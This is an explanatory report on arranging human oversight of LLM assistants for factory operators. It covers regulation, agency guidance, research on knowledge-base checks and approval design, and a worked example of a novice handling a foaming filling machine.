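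The technical report describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to have parts on requirements, guidance and examples. The British standards body BSI lists the same three arrangements in the series' scope. Work on the series was still under way in 2026, and the comment period for a draft of the part with examples closed on 11 April. Manufacturers who want to put AI inside a safety function therefore have less settled guidance than those who keep a conventional safety function around it.

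### What cyber agencies advise, and rules outside the EU

The most direct official advice on LLMs in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. It comes from CISA and eight other agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because LLMs can hallucinate.

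When AI only gives recommendations, the agencies suggest putting them through the plant's existing change management procedure, in which engineers review and approve changes. They are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They advise limiting such control without a human in the loop, and requiring a person to step in when, for example, a safety threshold is reached or another sensor gives a certain reading. The plant should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and its logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines.

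CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. They also warn that staff may lose the skills to run equipment manually. This advice is sound, but they give no data on how often human oversight helps to detect errors, as they claim it does. The guidance is voluntary and addresses companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water suppliers, though a detergent factory can also use parts of it.

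US workplace-safety duties apply whether an operator gets advice from a manual, a colleague or an LLM. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The federal standard on hazardous energy covers unjamming a machine that could start unexpectedly. Employers must have procedures for isolating the energy, train workers in them and inspect the procedures at least once a year. If an LLM left out the isolation step and somebody was injured, the employer could hardly use the LLM's answer to excuse missing training.

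According to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026), a conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 December 2026 included a forum on how to test the reliability of industrial AI agents and how the agents can work together. The forum creates no duties for factories, but it may influence later standards.

### Three assistants for one filling machine

The cases below all involve the same machine, to make the rules easier to compare. In each case, the assistant does not evaluate workers, because doing so would make it high-risk regardless of its other functions.

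| | Looks up manuals | Recommends settings | Changes settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act | Usually not | Only if its failure endangers people and the machine is of a type that needs third-party assessment | Same conditions, but a dangerous failure is more likely |
| AI literacy duty | Yes | Yes, unless it is high-risk AI in machinery | Yes, unless it is high-risk AI in machinery |
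| Machinery Regulation | Usually does not cover the tool | May cover the tool if it is a safety component | Covers the control system, and the factory may become the manufacturer |
| Cyber agencies' advice | Do not use it for safety decisions | Send recommendations through change management | Add points for human intervention and a way back to conventional control |

The look-up tool is subject to the fewest obligations. If it suggests the wrong grease temperature, the law treats this much like an error in a printed guide, and the employer remains responsible for safe work. The tool's provider must also make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

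An assistant that recommends settings is harder to classify. If it suggests a poor speed for a foaming detergent, the usual result is underfilled canisters, so the assistant's role is only to optimise performance. But a pressure it recommends could burst a pipe, and the classification then depends on what else protects the pipe. If an independent relief valve opens in time, a wrong recommendation may waste product without endangering anybody, and the assistant probably isn't a safety component. If the only protection is an operator who might notice the error, the assistant's failure could plausibly endanger people. The degree of influence the AI has over the hazard matters under the draft guidelines, but they do not settle how much an operator's approval reduces that influence.

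An agent that changes the pressure itself has more influence but still may not be high-risk. The Machinery Regulation's list of machinery for third-party assessment includes injection-moulding machines that workers load or unload by hand, but not filling machines. The same agent with the same dangerous fault could therefore be high-risk on the moulding machine but not on the filling machine. The filling machine's manufacturer would still have to make it safe, as would a factory that substantially modified it by adding the agent, but neither would have to meet the additional AI requirements due in 2028.

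### What the rules leave to the factory

The AI Act classifies AI by its purpose and the type of machine, even though the danger to an operator often depends on a single answer. A tool that was not sold as a safety system can still give instructions for work near live equipment. The Act does not require a factory to count that tool's wrong answers or find out how many of them operators follow.

General safety law partly fills the gap. For the jammed turntable, an EU employer has to assess the risks of the work and train the novice to isolate the power, whether or not the novice uses an assistant. A careful risk assessment would also cover what the assistant tells people about this job. But the law leaves the employer to decide how to check the assistant's answers, and whether to check them again after somebody updates the model or replaces the manual.

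## How should oversight of a shop-floor assistant be arranged?

A factory can catch an assistant's mistakes by checking its source documents, its answers, the action somebody is about to take, and the records afterwards. Checks on documents and answers matter most for a novice on the night shift, because they work even if the operator doesn't notice the mistake. Human approval is best kept for steps that could injure somebody or can't be undone, since people who must approve everything tend to approve without looking.

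Engineers have built many of these checks but have rarely measured how many mistakes they prevent. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* (Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, 2026) reviews research on LLMs in manufacturing and finds that most approaches do not adequately address human oversight, uncertainty or real-time validation of answers. It outlines a structure that would address all three, but presents it as a guide for future studies, not a validated framework.

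### Keeping bad advice out of the knowledge base

Suppose an operator cures a foaming filler by slowing it down. In the last version of the Delft group's assistant, that fix would reach the other shifts in four steps:

1. The operator fills in an issue report with the location, the problem, its cause and the solution. A chain of "why?" questions helps to find the root cause. For example, the filler foamed because it ran too fast, and it ran too fast because nobody changed the speed at the last changeover.
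2. The operator presses "check", and an LLM looks for faulty reasoning and for contradictions with earlier reports.
3. The operator revises the report if necessary and submits it to a queue.
4. An expert operator approves the report, which then enters the knowledge base.

The LLM can detect that a solution doesn't fit the stated cause. It can't determine whether slowing the filler cured the foam or the foam went away by itself, but an expert who knows the product might. Searching for contradictions between reports can mislead if the older report is wrong, so the expert should see both and decide which to keep.

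Nine people at one factory tried this path with a recent fault, and one manager praised the logic check. Kernan Freire and colleagues did not count how many faulty reports the LLM or the experts caught. They cite Xerox's Eureka system as an encouraging precedent. It gathered, validated and shared service engineers' fixes, and reportedly saved the company $100 million. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the validation contributed.

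Approval also takes experts' time. One line could have 30 breakdowns in a shift. If operators reported a tenth of them and each review took ten minutes, experts would spend an hour and a half a day reviewing reports from three shifts. By one operator's estimate, three teams would lose about as much time on faults that somebody had already solved. A plant therefore has to choose which reports to review.

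Jadhav and colleagues describe an assistant for a manufacturer of custom-built products. An LLM extracted facts from the manuals, such as which fault affects which component, and experts checked them before the assistant could use them. The researchers call this work labour-intensive and suggest that experts start with facts extracted with low confidence, unresolved duplicates and values that affect safety.

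Someone also has to maintain the entries after they are added. The Delft tests were too short to show who would do this in the long term. One participant wanted an engineer to confirm any change of settings. A sensible division would make engineers responsible for settings and machine modifications, and expert operators for fault reports, with one named person making sure that both groups keep up with the work.

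Outdated entries are harder to deal with than new ones because nothing brings them to an expert's attention. Kernan Freire and colleagues drew 19 design guidelines from their two years in the factories. These include making the knowledge base quick to change and continuously checking that its entries are still valid, for instance through operators' feedback or software that looks for conflicting entries. The team did not test either method. Operators can also only report errors they notice.

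A plant could close part of this gap by linking every entry to a machine part. When a mechanic replaced a valve, the software would withdraw all entries about that valve until an expert approved them again. However, the assistant would then have the least information just after a modification, when operators may particularly need its help.

At the two gas power plants, Fu and Gabriel avoid the problem by replacing the assistant's entire record of the control logic with a new export from the engineering software after a change to the control system, so the record never mixes old and new versions. Rebuilding it for seven controllers takes less than 30 seconds.

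Engineers at the plants usually exchanged the control logic as a PDF, so the team first had an AI model read all 6,979 pages of one. Only about half of the connections it extracted were correct. The team learned that the export existed only when they later asked the controls engineers. A detergent factory has no such file for its operators' tricks, but it may have one for settings or spare parts, and should look for it before giving printouts to a model.

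### Telling operators what the assistant cannot do

The Delft guidelines also recommend reminding operators that they remain responsible for their decisions, which could help them stay critical of the assistant's advice. Such a reminder is reasonable only if operators can see the source of the advice, reach an expert and stop the line.

Another guideline is to explain the assistant's strengths and weaknesses, including hallucinations and the influence of leading questions. For example, "Is the foam coming from a dirty nozzle?" can lead the assistant to agree, while "What can cause foam with error code 33?" is more likely to produce a list of causes to check.

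The experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that a general warning may do little. A specific notice, such as "this manual is older than the filler's new valve", at least gives the operator something to check. Nobody has compared how operators respond to the two kinds of warning.

Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that the assistant should also request critical information, such as a pressure level, when it has no reliable data from the machine. If a filler is foaming, for example, the assistant would need the product and the current speed before recommending a different speed.

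### Blocking answers that lack support

The Delft assistant kept answers from the manuals apart from those based on colleagues' reports, and listed the passages it had used. In the test at the second factory, one manager called this list excellent, and another also wanted to open the full documents. Being able to do so would help when a warning is in the paragraph before the retrieved passage.

Many people won't open the sources an assistant cites. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) surveyed users of an AI tool for human resources questions, and 52 percent never or rarely clicked the sources in its answers. The answer itself should therefore quote the sentence from the manual that it relies on. Safety warnings shouldn't depend on which passages the software retrieves. A fixed rule could place the isolation step at the top of every answer about clearing a jam.

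The assistant should decline to answer if the documents don't contain the answer. The Delft system relied on an instruction in the prompt for this, which a model may not follow. Fu and Gabriel built refusal into the software at the power plants. The software sorts each question into one of eight supported types, sometimes with an LLM's help, and declines if none fits. It also stops if it can't find the component, and asks the user to choose if several components share a name. The name RUNG_1 occurs in more than 150 places in one turbine's control logic, so a guess would almost certainly be wrong.

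This version scored 94 percent for correctness, compared with 85 percent for an earlier prototype, though an LLM graded the answers. All 40 test questions were of supported types, so the test doesn't show how reliably the assistant declines unsupported ones.

When the assistant refuses to answer, it should also show the operator whom to call. In the human resources survey, people who got a poor answer were more likely to rephrase the question than to turn to a person or another source. A novice who does the same may keep rewording the question while the filler continues to foam.

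Software can also compare an answer with fixed rules. O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, describe an assistant that IBM researchers built to help maintenance staff judge the condition of equipment. Conventional software first condenses work orders, meter readings and known types of failure into a structured summary. For a temperature or pressure, it calculates how unusual a reading *v* is:

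z = (v − average reading) / standard deviation

If a pump usually runs at 60 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a reading of 67 °C has a z-score of 3.5, and the software flags it if the score exceeds the chosen limit. The LLM receives only a summary. It writes an explanation and recommendations, and labels the equipment "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". Fixed rules separately determine the label using signs such as overdue work orders and abnormal readings, and the system revises or suppresses conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

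O'Donncha and colleagues evaluated the assistant on about 1,500 pieces of equipment at 14 sites. It labelled a substantial portion "Not Enough Data", which is more useful than a confident guess. They also compared a simple prompt with one that spelled out the rules. When the LLM had only work orders and basic equipment details, the detailed prompt raised its agreement with the rule-based label from 68 to 89 percent and reduced the average number of observations per report from 4.9 to 3.2. With either prompt, fewer than 1 percent of statements lacked support, according to an LLM judge.

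The rule check ran with both prompts, so the comparison shows the value of a better prompt, not of the check. A label can also agree with a rule and still be wrong, and the researchers don't report whether the flagged machines had faults. Maintenance staff overrode the assistant mainly because they had local knowledge or knew of planned changes. Rules can stop an LLM from contradicting the recorded evidence, but a person still has to supply relevant information that is missing from the records.

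The assistant that Jadhav and colleagues describe applies a similar idea to the user's question. One component compares the user's assumptions with the approved facts, so that a false assumption doesn't pass into the answer. If an operator asks how to adjust a valve that their model of filler doesn't have, such a check should point out the mistake.

In a first test with 20 questions from an expert, the assistant got 17 right when it followed links between related facts and 12 right when it only searched for text of similar meaning. With so few questions, the true accuracy of the better method could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. Experts later rated 71 answers to complex questions and found 48 fully correct, 15 entirely wrong and 8 in between. The wrong answers were also incomplete, and the experts' comments pointed to missing items. Approved facts therefore don't guarantee a good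 answer, because the search can miss some of them. The researchers did not separately measure the effect of checking users' assumptions.

### Matching the check to the consequences

Several recent proposals would make human oversight stricter as the possible harm grows. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) suggests that AI for predictive maintenance could run by itself under human supervision, while a decision to shut down production should require a person's approval or be left entirely to a person.

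Having the assistant ask for approval before every action would be simpler but probably less safe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people approve mechanically when they get too many requests, and that an agent that makes too few may ask only after an irreversible step. The right number of requests is an open research question. The table applies these ideas to a filling line, but nobody has tested this division of tasks in a factory.

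| Task | Who may act | Check before acting | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up, such as a grease temperature | Any trained operator | The source covers this machine and product | Question, answer and version of the source |
| Diagnosis, such as the cause of foam | Any trained operator, as long as the guards stay closed | Look at the suspected part or compare a sensor reading | Suggested cause and actual cause |
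| Setting change, such as a lower filling speed | The operator within an approved range, an expert or engineer outside it | Software compares the value with the range, and the operator watches the result | Old and new values, reason and result |
| Safety-related step, such as clearing a jam | Only a person with training and authorisation for that job | Follow the plant's approved procedure and confirm that the power is off | Who did the work and who confirmed the isolation |
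| Action by an AI agent | The agent within fixed limits if the change is easy to reverse, otherwise only after a named person approves | A separate device enforces the limits, and the approver sees the exact change | The agent's action, the approval and the result |

The right row depends on what the operator will do next, not on how the question sounds. At Oak Ridge, the question about the MCF OVERRIDE button looked like a simple look-up, but the button moves part of the machine, so anyone about to press it needs the check for a safety-related step. The assistant could apply that check automatically to questions about overrides, guards, pressure and chemicals.

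AI agents need the most preparation because they act without waiting for an operator to read anything. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes an LLM that operates a spray-coating machine from everyday-language commands. The researchers tested it on fifty generated commands. Even fifty correct results would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6 percent, which is too high if an error can hurt somebody.

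*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three common ways to involve people: they approve an action beforehand, review it afterwards, or step in when the agent detects a warning sign and pauses. Later review may be enough for a small change of speed, but it comes too late to prevent a burst pipe. Prior approval helps only if the request is specific. A shift lead can judge "raise the filling pressure from 2.0 to 2.4 bar for product 7508226" but learns almost nothing from "Allow this action?"

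The plant must also decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes that an agent should need human approval to restart a safety-critical industrial process, and should cancel or hold the action if the request times out. Engineers have to define what "hold" means on a real machine, because leaving a valve open can be as dangerous as opening it.

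### A foaming filler at three in the morning

A novice is alone on a line when the filler starts to foam and shows error code 33. The assistant suggests reducing the speed from 60 to 52 canisters a minute, which solved the problem according to a colleague's report. It also suggests cleaning the nozzle if it is dirty, which can cause foam according to the manual.

The novice should look at the machine before reading either suggestion. If detergent is leaking, a guard is open or a pressure alarm is sounding, they should stop the line and follow the emergency procedure, regardless of the assistant's answer.

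If the machine is safe, the novice can consider lowering the speed from 60 to 52. They check that the report concerns the same product, and the software confirms that 52 is within the range engineers have approved for it. The guards stay closed, and the novice can return to 60 within seconds. They can therefore **proceed**, changing only the speed and watching the next few minutes of production. The scale separately catches underfilled canisters. If the foam disappears, the novice records the change for the morning shift.

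The novice should call the on-call expert if the report concerns another product, the new speed is outside the range, the manual and the report disagree, the foam continues after one attempt, or they don't understand the suggestion. The assistant can prepare a summary of the product, error code, speed and steps taken so far, so the expert doesn't have to start from the beginning.

Cleaning the nozzle is different because it means opening the guard on a machine that could start unexpectedly. The novice should stop the line and keep it stopped until someone with the right training has isolated the power. If the expert doesn't answer, the novice should call the next person on the list and keep the line stopped, however clear the assistant's instructions are. The same applies if the assistant recommends adding a chemical or bypassing a sensor.

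When only production time is at stake, a simple comparison shows whether a call is worthwhile. If *q* is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, *L* the minutes lost if it is, and *c* the minutes a call takes, the novice should call when

q × L > c

Suppose one suggestion in five is wrong and calling for help takes 15 minutes. If a bad speed setting would lose ten minutes before the novice reversed it, the expected loss is two minutes, so trying it makes sense. If a bad pressure setting could ruin a seal and stop the line for three hours, the expected loss is 36 minutes, so the novice should call. The plant should do this arithmetic in advance and turn it into a short list of when to call, since nobody will do it while dealing with a fault. This calculation is not suitable for decisions that could injure somebody.

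Other industries give the person in charge similar choices. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of air traffic controllers, who can accept the AI's recommendation, adjust it, replace it with their own decision, ask colleagues, switch off an AI function or contact technical support. Novice operators can't use all of these options, because overriding advice takes experience. Calling someone and stopping the line have to be easy for them, and managers must not count a cautious stop against the shift.

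### Measuring whether the oversight works

Even with these checks, a plant still needs to know whether operators catch the remaining errors. It should track the share of wrong answers that operators accept (over-reliance) and the share of right answers they reject (under-reliance). The plant can't measure either rate from complaints, so an expert should check a random sample of all answers against both the manual and the machine. The expert also has to find out what the operator did in response to each one, for example from the setting they entered.

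Measuring over-reliance takes a long time if the assistant makes few errors. If it gives 200 answers a week and 5 percent are wrong, an expert who reviews 40 of them each week would find about two wrong answers, or about 30 after 15 weeks. If operators had accepted 12 of those 30, the measured over-reliance rate would be 40 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 58 percent.

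Planted errors give results sooner. During training, operators could receive a mix of right and wrong answers and say what they would do with each. Companies shouldn't plant errors on a running line, where somebody might act on them. Operators may do better in training than in everyday work because they expect a test, so training results complement the random sample but can't replace it. *FactoryLLM*, an open test environment, lets companies compare models on their own documents, but it tests the assistant's answers, not what operators do with them.

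The number of escalations is hard to interpret by itself. A month with few calls may mean that the assistant solved most problems, or that novices were afraid to wake anyone. It helps to record how often the expert changed the plan, and to check the random sample for cases where the operator should have called. If experts almost never change the plan, the threshold for calling may be too low.

Response times should be measured from the operator's first call to usable advice, separately for day and night. The share of calls that get usable advice within ten minutes is more informative than the average, which can hide long waits. If nine calls take two minutes and the tenth takes an hour, the average is under eight minutes, even though one novice was on their own for an hour. Approval times are also worth recording, since an approver who accepts every request within three seconds probably isn't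 reading them.

CISA and its partner agencies recommend that plants regularly review such indicators with operators and vendors, and set thresholds below which they return to their conventional systems. For example, a plant might switch off recommendations for settings if the sample contains a dangerous one. Team results are enough for these decisions and are less likely than individual scores to make operators fear surveillance.

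Good results could also justify fewer checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as AI agents prove reliable. But 300 faultless speed changes would only show that the error rate for such changes is probably below 1 percent, and would provide no evidence about pressure changes.

Neither study of a deployed system provides the most important figures. Fu and Gabriel couldn't collect usage data centrally because of the power plants' security rules, and they report no change in operators' response times. O'Donncha and colleagues explain why staff overrode the assistant, but they don't report how often this happened or how many wrong recommendations staff accepted.

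### Do the checks use up the time saved?

Even with this much checking, an assistant may be faster than asking a colleague for some tasks. Maintenance staff told O'Donncha and colleagues that reviewing one piece of equipment took 20 to 30 minutes, mostly to gather data from several systems. The IBM assistant produces its report in 15 to 30 seconds, so even if a person then spent five minutes checking it, the review would take far less time. But the 20-to-30-minute figure is an estimate from conversations, the researchers did not time the human check, and an operator with a jammed machine has less data to gather.

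Whether an assistant saves time on a filling line depends on how the plant distributes its checks. Suppose operators ask 20 questions a day and each answer saves three minutes, or an hour in total. If they spend 15 seconds checking each of 14 look-ups, two minutes on each of five diagnoses or setting changes, and 15 minutes on one call to an expert, checking takes 28.5 minutes and the line still gains about half an hour a day. If a shift lead had to spend five minutes approving every answer, checking would take 100 minutes, which is 40 more than the assistant saves.

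Reviewing one new fault report would take another ten minutes, and the expert who answers the call also loses fifteen minutes. Counting both leaves a gain of only six or seven minutes. However, many of these calls would happen without the assistant. Operators would also have to isolate the power before clearing a jam without it, and this takes just as long when a colleague gives the advice.

The objection is strongest for questions an experienced operator can answer from memory and for tasks where every suggestion needs an expert's approval anyway. In those cases, a plant may do better with a printed card at the machine or a direct line to the expert.
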